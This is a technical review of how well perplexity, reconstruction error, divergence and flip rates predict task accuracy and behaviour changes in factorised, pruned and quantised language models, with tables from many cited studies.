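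The formula makes implausible predictions whether the fitted b is positive or negative. If b is positive, it predicts more damage when more parameters are kept, and if b is negative, it predicts that matrices with flatter spectra are easier to compress. The explanation would make sense if the code used the share of parameters removed, but then the definition would be wrong. The paper doesn't report a and b, so anyone who wants to use the formula first has to fit it by compressing and testing a set of models.

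The theory behind the formula is a lower bound on the weight error. The k largest squared singular values can't add up to more than kσ₁², which is k/ρ of the squared norm. Truncation to rank k therefore leaves a squared error of at least

1 − k/ρ

of the squared norm. In the example with stable rank 1.3, keeping one singular value gives a bound of 23%, which is exactly the true error. Keeping two gives a bound of −54%, while the true error is 3.8%. The bound is empty whenever the rank kept exceeds the stable rank.

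This covers most practical settings. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random numbers has a stable rank of about 1,024, and factorising it at rank 1,024 halves its parameters. So even for random numbers, the bound is informative only when compression removes more than half of the parameters. A trained matrix with a few dominant singular values has a lower stable rank, so it must be compressed even further before the bound is informative.

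To extend the bound from one matrix to the whole model, Xu replaces k/ρ with γ/ρ, which makes the minimum error 1 − γ/ρ. This formula divides the ratio γ by the stable rank ρ, whereas the predictor multiplies them. It also replaces the rank k, which is often in the hundreds or thousands, with a fraction below one. With a stable rank of 50 and half of the parameters kept, truncation would lose at least 99% of the squared norm. Xu calls the argument heuristic and says that a rigorous derivation remains open.

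### Predicting the loss without knowing the cut

For plain SVD, the best formula on five of the six tests uses only the stable rank and the size of the original model. It omits γ, so it predicts the loss without a measure of how much the compression removed.

A floor effect is the likely reason. Plain SVD reduces most models to chance accuracy, and the fraction of accuracy they lose then depends only on their original accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 25% on a four-option test loses 69% of its accuracy, and one that falls from 50% to 25% loses half. Larger models start higher, so model size predicts the loss. This may also be why plain SVD gave the highest correlations in the paper, between 0.91 and 0.95 on the single tests, when it compressed both kinds of layer. If so, these correlations would not help someone find a compression setting that preserves accuracy.

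Perplexity can keep rising after accuracy has fallen to chance, as it did with plain SVD on LLaMA-7B. This may partly explain why the formulas predict perplexity so badly.

Xu also argues that attention is more predictable than the feed-forward layers because of how errors combine. A feed-forward layer multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so the effect of an error depends on where it falls. If the gate's output is (1, 0), an error in the first entry of the other vector passes through in full and an error in the second disappears. The singular values do not capture this. The mechanism is real, but correlations of 0.890 and 0.839 from 16 points each are too close to establish a difference, and under SVD-LLM the feed-forward layers were more predictable.

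A simulation with random matrices, from which Xu concludes that attention is more sensitive to compression, has a related problem. As the share of parameters kept fell from 87% to 10%, the relative error of an attention layer grew 13-fold and that of a feed-forward layer 3-fold. But the attention error grew by a larger factor only because it started lower. It was smaller at every share, for example 7% against 34% with 87% of parameters kept, and 39% against 78% with 49% kept.

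### Reconstruction error over five pruning levels

Reconstruction error on real inputs has better support as a predictor of accuracy, though mainly from one model. In *OMP-MoE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) prune whole experts from mixture-of-experts models rather than factorise the weights. They minimise each layer's output error after the deletion.

The method runs calibration text through the model, records what each expert contributes to a layer's output, and picks the experts to keep one at a time. If R is the part of the output that the chosen experts don't yet account for, adding an expert with contribution V lowers the squared error by

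2⟨R, V⟩ − ‖V‖²,

where ⟨R, V⟩ is the inner product. Suppose that three experts contribute (3, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3), which add up to (5, 3). At the start, their gains are 21, 16 and 9, so the method keeps (3, 0). The remainder is then (2, 3), and the gains of the other two are 4 and 9. The method keeps (0, 3) next, although it ranked last at the start, because (3, 0) already covers much of what (2, 0) would add.

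Li and colleagues tried removing five different proportions of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, added up the relative squared errors of all layers for each, and fitted a straight line relating this sum to average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests. The last column gives the accuracy the line predicts.

| Experts removed | Reconstruction error | Accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
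| 0% | 0.00 | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 2.63 | 64.3% | 63.1% |
| 60% | 5.39 | 54.6% | 59.0% |
| 75% | 17.05 | 42.9% | 41.7% |

The line explains about 95% of the variance in accuracy. Its largest error, 4.4 points, is at 60%, just after accuracy starts to collapse, where a forecast would be most useful.

Five points are also too few to trust a line with two fitted parameters. Refitted without the model that lost 75% of its experts, the line predicts 27% accuracy for that model, below the 34% expected from guessing on these tests. The error may also add little information beyond the share of experts removed. A straight line in that share explains 74% of the variance, a line in its square explains 92%, and a line in its cube explains 98%. Choosing the cube after seeing the data favours it unfairly, but the fits still show that five levels of one method can't separate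 the two predictors.

In a more informative test, Li and colleagues removed half of the experts each time and varied only how the cuts were spread over the layers. Spreading them by reconstruction error alone gave an average accuracy of 61.8%, the same as they report for removing half of the experts from every layer. Adding a penalty for deleting experts that the router uses heavily raised it to 64.3%. After the cuts, the router redistributes its weight among the remaining experts, which reconstruction error does not account for.

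### Which tasks perplexity tracks

If singular values can't replace testing the compressed model, measuring its perplexity takes the next least compute. Xu correlated perplexity on WikiText-2 with accuracy on each of the six tests. The paper lists the correlations as positive numbers, although accuracy should fall as perplexity rises.

| Test | Task | Text scored | Options | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
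| HellaSwag | Choose how a passage continues | Whole sentence | 4 | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Choose the physically sensible method | Whole sentence | 2 | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | Whole answer | 4 | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | Whole answer | 4 | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which noun fits a gap | Whole sentence | 2 | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | One token | 2 | 0.20 |

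BoolQ is the clearest example of how perplexity and accuracy can diverge. Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" and compression produces the following probabilities. Perplexity here is one divided by the probability of the right answer.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Perplexity | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Compressed, version A | 0.06 | 0.03 | 16.7 | Yes |
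| Compressed, version B | 0.44 | 0.46 | 2.3 | No |

Version A has ten times the original's perplexity but still gives the right answer, because both options lost the same proportion of their probability. Version B has a much lower perplexity than version A but gets the question wrong.

On HellaSwag, a model has to predict ordinary prose well to prefer the right ending, which is also what perplexity measures. Xu explains the link algebraically by noting that an option's score is its length times the negative logarithm of its perplexity, so lower perplexity gives a higher score. This can't be the whole explanation, because lower perplexity also raises the scores of the wrong options, and accuracy depends only on the gap between the right option's score and theirs.

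The explanation for WinoGrande is also incomplete. Xu attributes its weaker correlation to the removal of questions that a model could answer from superficial word patterns. But HellaSwag's questions were also filtered against a model, and HellaSwag has the strongest correlation.

A damaged model may also come to favour one of the two BoolQ labels. Li and colleagues tested six methods, using each to remove half of the experts from GPT-OSS-20B. The resulting models scored between 42% and 75% on BoolQ, with three below the 50% expected from random guessing, while their HellaSwag accuracies stayed between 31% and 38%.

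Perplexity can be a good predictor of average accuracy over several multiple-choice tests. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite and then applied one of three further compression methods. The four resulting models ranked in the same order by perplexity, on both WikiText-2 and C4, as by average accuracy over eight tests.

### When the model has to write the answer

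Perplexity can miss damage to what a model knows. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called LLM-KICK from existing datasets and used it to test pruned and quantised versions of Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. Perplexity hardly changed until pruning had removed 45% to 60% of the weights. But accuracy on factual questions answered from memory stayed within 5% of the original only until about 20–25% of the weights had been removed, then dropped sharply.

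The pruned models did much better when the prompt included documents that contained the answer. Vicuna-7B then stayed within 5% of its original score with about 40% of its weights removed, and the 13-billion-parameter version with about 50%. Pruning evidently destroyed stored facts before the ability to find a fact in a text. Jaiswal and colleagues also compared a pruned large model with an unpruned small one. Vicuna-13B, pruned to the size of Vicuna-7B, scored at most 46.3% on MMLU, compared with 46.7% for the unpruned Vicuna-7B.

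Khanal and Capone (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance*, found a larger gap. They removed half of the weights in Llama 2 7B with SparseGPT and tested it on 5,000 instructions. Perplexity rose by 1.4%, while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 65%. The relative drop is large because the original model matched only 2.4% of the references, or about 121 answers, and the pruned model matched about 42. An overlap score that gives partial credit is probably a fairer measure of the damage, and it fell by 34%.

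Khanal and Capone propose replacing perplexity with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the original and pruned models' output distributions from their average. It rose steadily as they pruned more, so it followed the decline in answer quality better than perplexity did. But SparseGPT had a higher divergence than Wanda, another pruning method, at pruning levels up to 50%, even though its answers at 50% were better on all three measures of overlap. Perplexity ranked the two correctly. They suggest that SparseGPT's divergence is higher because it adjusts the remaining weights, which changes the model but also repairs it.

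*Damage Predicts Recovery* has the clearest recent results. It compresses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in six ways and tests it on financial tasks. SmoothQuant stores the weights in 8 bits, while GPTQ, AWQ and plain rounding store them in 4 bits. SparseGPT and Wanda remove half of the weights.

| Method | Perplexity, WikiText | Classification | Numerical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.2 | 65.4 | 62.7 |
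| SmoothQuant | 7.3 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.5 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.6 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Plain rounding | 8.0 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT | 9.6 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda | 18.2 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the models by perplexity misplaces only GPTQ, and only on the numerical questions, where GPTQ scores almost 4 points below AWQ and a fraction of a point below plain rounding. The two badly damaged models can be identified by their perplexity, so perplexity fails as a predictor only where models differ little in perplexity.

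The researchers also scored the two groups of tasks differently. For classification, they compared the probabilities of the labels. For the numerical questions, the model generated up to 2,048 tokens, and another language model judged the result. Perplexity may therefore fail as a predictor because of generation as much as arithmetic. Running on to the token limit is a kind of damage that can appear only in generated text. The original models reached the limit on fewer than 4% of the questions, but the worst pruned model reached it on about 45%, usually while repeating itself.

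Classification losses did not predict numerical losses either. After compression with SparseGPT, Llama lost 13.6 points on classification and 18.3 on numerical questions, while Qwen3-8B lost only 3.5 points on classification but 21.5 on numerical questions.

Li and colleagues report more extreme results. They compared their method with five others that delete or merge experts, each removing half of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. LongBench tests a model's answers about long documents.

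| Method | Eight multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | LongBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.2% | 89.1% | 57.8 |
| OMP-MoE | 64.3% | 53.1% | 52.3 |
| MoNE | 59.0% | 21.0% | 49.6 |
| NAEE | 54.5% | 23.6% | 47.0 |
| HC-SMoE | 53.6% | 0.7% | 28.4 |
| DiEP | 51.1% | 0.7% | 32.9 |
| MC-SMoE | 38.4% | 0.5% | 50.4 |

The multiple-choice average ranks the methods almost correctly for GSM8K, with only MoNE and NAEE swapped, but it does not predict their scores. NAEE and HC-SMoE differ by one point on multiple choice, yet NAEE solves almost a quarter of the mathematics problems and HC-SMoE almost none. On LongBench even the ranking is wrong, since the worst model on multiple choice comes second among the compressed models.

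The calibration text matters as much as the method. When Li and colleagues calibrated on mathematical text instead of general text, removing half of the experts left GSM8K accuracy at 89.8%, slightly above the original model's. With calibration on code, HumanEval fell only from 93.3% to 89.6%. A reconstruction error of 2.63 measured on general text therefore can't predict a mathematics score, which depends on whether the calibration text activated the experts used for mathematics.

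### Generated answers from factorised models

All of these generated-answer results come from pruning or quantisation. Hu and colleagues removed 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's parameters by factorisation and tested the models on multiple-choice and generated answers, so the two can be compared directly. The multiple-choice column gives the share of the original margin above guessing that each model kept, and the other columns give the share of the original score.

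| Method | Multiple choice | HumanEval | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAES-SVD | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| SVD-LLM | 86% | 83% | 90% |
| ASVD | 66% | 62% | 59% |

After the score expected from guessing is subtracted, the three kinds of test agree to within about 7 points. Generated answers therefore need not collapse as they did in the pruned mixture-of-experts models, at least when compression is mild and the calibration text is general-purpose.

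However, the agreement can depend on which generation tasks researchers test. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, D²-MoE removed 24% of Qwen3-30B-A3B by factorising its experts. The compressed model kept 93% of the margin above guessing on MMLU and 96% of the score on GSM8K, but only 62% on programming and 57% on the AIME mathematics competition. The original model solves nearly every GSM8K problem, so it can probably lose some ability before failing them, but it solves only half of the AIME problems, which also need longer solutions.

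## Changed answers and changed behaviour at unchanged accuracy

Compression can reduce a model's accuracy without a corresponding change in perplexity. It can also change the model's answers in ways that a fidelity metric detects but accuracy does not. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After compression, 50 of those answers become wrong and 50 of the 300 wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, although one question in ten has a different result.

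*Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls each of these changes a flip, so the flip rate in the example is 10%. Accuracy only loosely limits the flip rate. A model that scores 70% before and after compression could have a flip rate as low as zero or as high as 60%, which would happen if all 300 wrong answers became right and 300 right ones became wrong.

### Answers that flip

In that paper, Microsoft researchers quantised chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, along with a few others, and tested them on ten tasks. The table gives some of their results. Bitsandbytes is a quantisation library.

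| Model | Task | Compression | Original accuracy | Change in points | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | GPTQ, 8 bits | 47.2% | +0.1 | 0.6% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | GPTQ, 4 bits | 47.2% | −0.6 | 8.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | MMLU | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 63.2% | −0.8 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | PIQA | bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 77.2% | 0.0 | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | 54.6% | −0.3 | 14.3% |
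| Command R+ | GSM8K | bitsandbytes, 8 bits | 69.5% | 0.0 | 12.4% |

These figures leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add 20% to 40% to the flips on multiple-choice tasks. Removing layers or individual weights similarly caused flips to rise steadily while accuracy barely changed. SliceGPT, which shrinks matrices by deleting rows and columns, caused many flips even when it deleted very little.

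Flips nearly cancel even though, on a four-option question, a right answer can go wrong in three ways and a wrong answer can come right in only one. The researchers attribute this to the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers are easier to change. Quantising the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected by chance. These corrections added about 2.4 percentage points to accuracy, while right answers that became wrong removed 3.2.

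*Dobi-SVD* (2025) gives examples of questions that LLaMA-7B answered correctly only after factorisation, and suggests that truncation removed noise. Such examples are weak evidence that compression improved a model, because almost any disturbance would produce some. The number of right answers that became wrong matters as much.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons, each between a quantised model and its original on one task. The median flip rate was 12.0%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In the 145 comparisons where accuracy was identical, the median flip rate was still 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

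Flips also limit how precisely a test can measure the change in accuracy. If a share p of n answers flip and the gains and losses nearly cancel, the standard error of the change is about √(p/n), which is 1 point in the example with 1,000 questions. At a flip rate of 12%, Singh calculates that a test needs 1,855 questions to have an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within 2 points of each other. In a separate experiment with GPTQ and AWQ, drawing a different calibration sample from the same source reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. The same caution applies to comparing factorisation methods whose average scores differ by a point or two.

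A factorised model can keep its accuracy on one task and get worse on others. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested several SVD-based methods under one protocol. After ASVD removed 20% of the parameters in LLaMA-7B's factorised layers, accuracy on BoolQ went from 73.7% to 74.3%, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 72.6% to 62.8% and perplexity on C4 rose from 7.2 to 11.0.

A model can also get a respectable score by giving the same answer to every question. MoDeGPT, another low-rank method, cut the BoolQ accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.1% to 41.2% with 20% removed. Shao and colleagues attribute the drop to a strong bias towards one label. With 40% removed, accuracy rose to 62.2%. Three other compressed versions of the model scored exactly 37.8%. These last two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered "yes" and the others always answered "no".

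### Divergence and changed tokens

Across the Microsoft researchers' models and quantisation schemes, KL divergence and flips on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.981. The correlation is this high partly because the models ranged from having almost no flips to having more than a tenth of their answers changed.

Their argument that random noise leaves perplexity unchanged depends on noisy probabilities that need not add up to one, unlike a real model's. They added noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B Chat, and perplexity stayed at 5.70 however strong the noise was. At the strongest setting, the share of tokens that the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, and the KL divergence was 5.67. If the noisy probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, noise that averages zero raises the average negative log-probability by exactly the expected KL divergence. Even the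 weakest noise, with a divergence of 0.20, would then raise perplexity to about 7.0. Gains and losses on the true tokens can still cancel, and the researchers found them roughly symmetric in quantised versions of Llama 2 13B.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied how divergence leads to changed choices in 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The copies were made by rounding, pruning, removing layers or adding noise, and none was made by factorisation. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio counted how often their most probable next tokens differed.

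**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the compressed model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.1. The average total variation over a text was close to the share of tokens on which the top choice changed. The ratio of that share to the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered models. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that roughly one top choice in twenty has changed.

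KL divergence is harder to interpret. If compression shifts the token scores by a small amount, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to the shift, while KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. The share of top choices that change is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, and Felicio found that the factor varies from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. At a divergence of 0.01, between 1.3% and 5.7% of top choices would change.

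Averaging causes most of this variation. An average divergence of 0.01 over 100 tokens could come from a single token with a divergence of 1, in which case at most one top choice can change. It could also come from a divergence of 0.01 at every token, in which case the top choice could change wherever the leading candidates were nearly tied. Mathematical solutions are closer to the first case because the model predicts most of their tokens with near certainty.

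Among compressions of one model on one text, KL divergence put only 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order. Across models and texts, it misordered 10.8% of pairs, and total variation misordered 1.3%. A divergence published for one model is therefore a poor benchmark for another.

None of these measures shows whether the changed choices make the answers worse. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL divergence (0.10) on GSM8K text and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Magnitude pruning lowered the GSM8K score by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8.

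A divergence can also be large when few answers change. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, quantised Teuken-7B, a European language model, to 4 bits. Accuracy on PIQA fell from 68.9% to 68.7% and 4.84% of answers flipped, but the total variation was 0.56. They measured total variation on the first token after the prompt, whereas the PIQA score depends on the whole text of each option, so much of the shift probably didn't affect which option the model chose.

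### Privacy, fairness and bias

Accuracy tests rarely cover behaviour such as repeating private information. The 2024 paper *Beyond Perplexity* tested pruned and quantised models for several kinds of harm. It is unrelated to the 2026 study of the same name, which covers models trained with factorised weights. Toxicity fell in heavily pruned versions of Llama 2, because the models no longer wrote proper English and the classifier rated the gibberish harmless. Stereotyping in question answering stayed the same or grew.

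The average bias score stayed stable while scores for particular groups changed, much as accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Quantising Llama 2 13B to 8 bits raised its bias score on questions about age by 9.4 points, but lowered its score on questions combining race and gender by 1.2 points.

Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) extended this kind of test to factorisation in *Decomposed Trust* (ACL Findings 2026). They compressed Llama 2 13B with plain SVD, FWSVD and BASEL, which chooses directions by their meaning for the model's tasks. They also tested plain SVD on Qwen 2.5 7B, but only for robustness and leakage of training data. Their compression percentages are the share of the sum of singular values that each method kept, which does not translate directly into a share of parameters.

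To test privacy in conversation, they put details such as names and social security numbers into the prompt and asked the model for them. Some prompts also included example dialogues in which the model refuses. To test fairness, they asked the model to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and compared groups by race, sex and age. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people the model predicts are high earners. To get the odds gap, they calculated this difference separately for actual high earners and for everyone else, and took the larger one. The table gives the results for Llama 2 13B, with dashes where the paper lists no figure.

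| Method | Singular-value sum kept | Details leaked, no examples | Details leaked, examples of refusing | Parity gap | Odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| SVD | 70% | 47.3% | 23.6% | 2.00% | 4.67% |
| SVD | 50% | 56.6% | 29.2% | 2.17% | 2.78% |
| SVD | 30% | – | – | 3.50% | 8.61% |
| FWSVD | 70% | 26.3% | 13.3% | – | – |
| FWSVD | 50% | 49.2% | 25.1% | 0.02% | 16.67% |
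| FWSVD | 30% | – | – | 3.17% | 4.28% |
| BASEL | 70% | 42.0% | 21.4% | – | – |
| BASEL | 50% | 42.4% | 27.3% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| BASEL | 30% | – | – | 8.33% | 18.72% |

Every compressed model leaked several times as many personal details as the original. Asante and colleagues argue that truncation removes part of the direction in the activations that triggers a refusal, but their refusal rates fit this explanation poorly. Without examples, the original refused only 2.4% of requests, so fewer refusals can explain at most 2.4 percentage points of the increase in leaks. With examples of refusing, the SVD model that kept 70% refused as often as the original (49%) but leaked seven times as much. Another possible explanation is that the compressed models copy text from the prompt more readily, but the paper does not test this.

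The fairness results are harder to interpret. The original model's gaps are so close to zero that it probably gave almost everyone the same prediction, which would make it useless for the task even though it counts as fair by this measure. FWSVD's odds gap of 16.67% is one in six, and because its parity gap is only 0.02%, the odds gap may come from a single person in a small group. BASEL also stayed close to the original until it kept only 30%.

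The compressed models leaked less training data. The researchers prompted the models with text from a public collection of emails and checked whether they reproduced the address that came next. The compressed models had leakage rates between 0.002% and 0.79%. The paper lists 3.99% for the original, but that is also its figure for a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and the version without fine-tuning leaked 1.91%.

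Models also generally became more robust to altered inputs after factorisation. On Llama 2 13B, rewording questions to mislead the model reduced accuracy by less in 19 of 27 comparisons. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the fall on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing shrank from 63.4 points to 0.02. But a model that gives every question the same label would show no fall at all. The paper reports only the falls, not the accuracy on the unaltered questions, so readers can't tell real robustness from a collapse to one label.

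These results show that factorisation changes behaviour in ways a benchmark average would not reveal. But plain SVD often reduces accuracy to chance, so the results leave open whether behaviour also changes when accuracy is unchanged.

### When closeness to the original is the goal

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts those that agree with its own choices. Differences between the models can therefore lead to rejected proposals, whether or not they would make the answer worse. When the models sample their tokens, the probability that the large model accepts a proposal is exactly one minus the total variation distance between their distributions. When they always take the most probable token, the large model accepts a proposal only if both models rank the same token first. In tests with the serving software vLLM, Felicio used total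 variation to predict acceptance in this second case, with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%.

Closeness to the original also matters when an organisation replaces a model it has already tested and approved. In the example with 1,000 questions, the replacement gets 50 of the 700 answers that the organisation had found correct wrong, or 7%. Users may have built procedures around those answers, and the approval no longer covers them. Closeness matters too when a new model has to reproduce stored answers, or when tests compare a new version's output with the old one's. With a low flip rate, more of the earlier evidence still applies, but privacy and fairness still have to be tested because the changes may be concentrated there. A close replacement also keeps the original's faults. In the 2024 safety study, Llama 2's predictions were still worse for African American English after compression.

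Someone choosing a compressed model for a new task usually needs only good answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* accepts that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the task. A fidelity metric could mislead here because it counts corrected mistakes, such as LASER's gains on factual questions, as damage. It also rates the two pruned Gemma models as equal, although one solved far more problems than the other.

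## What factorisation papers measure, and why

Factorisation methods nearly always minimise a fidelity metric, which measures how closely the compressed model matches the original, but most factorisation papers now report task scores too. This partly answers a common complaint that compression research measures fidelity instead of task performance. Jaiswal and colleagues made that complaint about pruning and quantisation papers in 2023, writing that most relied heavily on perplexity.

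### Twelve methods

The table covers, in order, five methods with matrix factors, three with Kronecker products and four with tensor formats, all from 2019 to 2026. The selection favours variety, so it under-represents the many recent SVD methods, and it leaves out papers that only compare existing methods. Classification shares a column with multiple choice because in both the model picks from fixed options. SQuAD fits neither task column because its answers are passages copied from a given text.

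| Method | Quantity minimised | Headline result | Multiple-choice or classification tasks | Generated-answer tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FWSVD | Weight error, weighted by Fisher information | Average score on eight tasks | Language understanding | None |
| LASER | Weight error of one matrix, which the method chooses by accuracy | Accuracy on factual questions | True-or-false statements, professions and others | Short factual answers |
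| SAES-SVD | Output error, corrected for earlier layers | Perplexity and average accuracy | Seven tests | HumanEval, GSM8K |
| ZS-SVD | Output error, then the predicted change in loss | Perplexity and average accuracy | Seven tests | None |
| AA-SVD | Output error of each matrix, then of each block | Perplexity and average accuracy | Seven tests | None |
| word2ket | Loss on the task | F1 on SQuAD | None | Summarisation, translation |
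| KroneckerBERT | Weight error at the start, then differences from BERT's layer outputs | GLUE average and F1 on SQuAD | GLUE | None |
| Krony-PT | Weight error at the start, then next-token loss | Perplexity on three texts | None | None |
| TensorSLM | Weight error of each token's vector | Change in log-perplexity | Sentiment, four commonsense tests | None |
| LeSTD | Weight error | Perplexity and accuracy | MathQA | GSM8K, TruthfulQA |
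| LatentLLM | Joint output error of a pair of matrices | Perplexity, and TextVQA for image models | ScienceQA | TextVQA |
| EinSort | Error in the weights or the key–value cache | Perplexity with a compressed cache | None | GSM8K, TextVQA and robot tasks, in an appendix |

Eleven of the twelve papers use weight error or output error to compute their factors or the factors' starting values. Word2ket instead trains its factors from random values. All the papers except Krony-PT report at least one task score.

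Only six papers report results on generated answers, and some of their tests leave little room for a loss to show because the uncompressed models already score low. In LeSTD, the uncompressed models score between 11% and 23% on GSM8K. LeSTD measures TruthfulQA by word overlap with a reference answer, and the uncompressed models score only 0.06 to 0.08. It reports these scores to two decimal places, so the smallest visible change is more than a tenth of the score. MoBE's fifteen tests, which include competition mathematics and programming, are unusually hard for this literature.

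### Why researchers minimise error

Squared error has an exact solution. Sinha and Fleuret prove a general version that covers most of the activation-aware objectives. For any two sets of inputs A and B, the rank-k matrix Ŵ that minimises ‖WA − ŴB‖ is

Ŵ = SVDₖ(WABᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹L) L⁻¹, where BBᵀ = LLᵀ

and SVDₖ means truncation to k terms. If A and B are both the original inputs, this reduces to SVD-LLM's whitening. Other choices of A and B give the objectives that account for compression in earlier layers.

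As in SVD-LLM, the calculation uses the calibration data only through products such as BBᵀ, which take much less memory to store than the activations. With the calibration set that Hu and colleagues consider, 128 samples of 2,048 tokens, storing the activations for one matrix with 4,096 inputs would take about 1.07 billion numbers, while storing the covariance takes 16.8 million. No comparable formula exists for the matrix that maximises the number of correct answers.

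This argument is weaker for tensors. The best approximation by a sum of Kronecker products can be computed exactly once the factor shapes are fixed, but Tarasov and colleagues point out that a tensor may have no best CP approximation at a given rank, and that finding a tensor's exact CP rank is NP-hard. Researchers who use CP still minimise weight error, but with iterative algorithms that may stop short of the optimum.

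Fidelity metrics also need no labelled answers, which *Damage Predicts Recovery* gives as the reason perplexity is a common quick check after compression. LeSTD needs no data at all. But unlabelled text still favours some tasks over others. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) compared calibration sets across several methods and models and found substantial differences in task performance.

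Another reason is that a compressed model should still be useful for every task. Sinha and Fleuret write that training a small model from scratch for a specialised task sacrifices the broad abilities of a large pretrained one. Compressing a model to maximise its score on a single benchmark could also sacrifice these abilities.

*Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) tests a milder form of this concern. The method learns which directions to keep by gradient descent on WikiText-2's training text, using either the loss on that text or distillation from the original model. With 30% removed from two OPT models, the version trained on the loss had lower perplexity on WikiText-2's test text than the uncompressed models. The paper attributes this to specialisation on such text. General ability did not seem to suffer. On Llama 2 7B, both versions had a mean accuracy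 6.7 to 10.5 points above the best training-free SVD method.

Accuracy is also hard to optimise because, as Xu notes, it depends only on how the options rank, so it changes in steps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so methods that rely on gradients, such as ZS-SVD's scoring and AA-SVD's refinement, need a smoother quantity. In TensorSLM, Xu and colleagues use log-perplexity because perplexity itself grows exponentially as compression increases.

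Testing with perplexity is also much faster than testing with generated answers. Solgi and colleagues report that ASVD's search for ranks, which uses perplexity, takes about 1.5 GPU-hours for Llama 2 7B and 4.5 for the 13B version. If generating answers took 35 times as long as scoring given text, roughly the gap Hangya and colleagues found, the search on the 7B model would take about 50 GPU-hours. Solgi and colleagues' own method sets ranks with a formula and needs no search.

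These reasons explain why a method's inner loop uses an error measure, but they don't justify leaving task accuracy out of the final evaluation, which happens only a few times per model.

### What a small error can miss

The exact solution is optimal for each matrix separately, so it does not account for errors that accumulate across layers or determine how to divide the parameters between matrices. Sinha and Fleuret argue that measuring each layer's sensitivity separately, as ASVD does, would be a poor guide for their method, because the later refinement of whole blocks changes the factors.

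Reporting task accuracy helps only if damage to the model lowers its scores on the chosen tasks. Shao and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters from the factorised layers of the base version of Qwen3-8B. A model that guessed would score 36% on their seven multiple-choice tests, 20% on MathQA and 25% on the mathematics questions in MMLU.

| Method | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 | Seven tests | MathQA | MMLU mathematics |
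| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 7.0 | 11.8 | 70.4% | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| MoDeGPT | 10.3 | 22.5 | 59.7% | 27.9% | 29.7% |
| Basis Sharing | 11.1 | 31.7 | 58.8% | 33.1% | 34.7% |
| SVD-LLM | 11.1 | 33.9 | 59.5% | 33.0% | 35.5% |
| ASVD | 11.9 | 20.5 | 64.1% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Dobi-SVD | 51.2 | 236.7 | 40.0% | 20.6% | 26.4% |

MoDeGPT keeps 69% of the original model's margin above guessing on the seven tests, but about 10% on MMLU mathematics. Most SVD papers report tests like those seven, so their averages would not show most of this loss.

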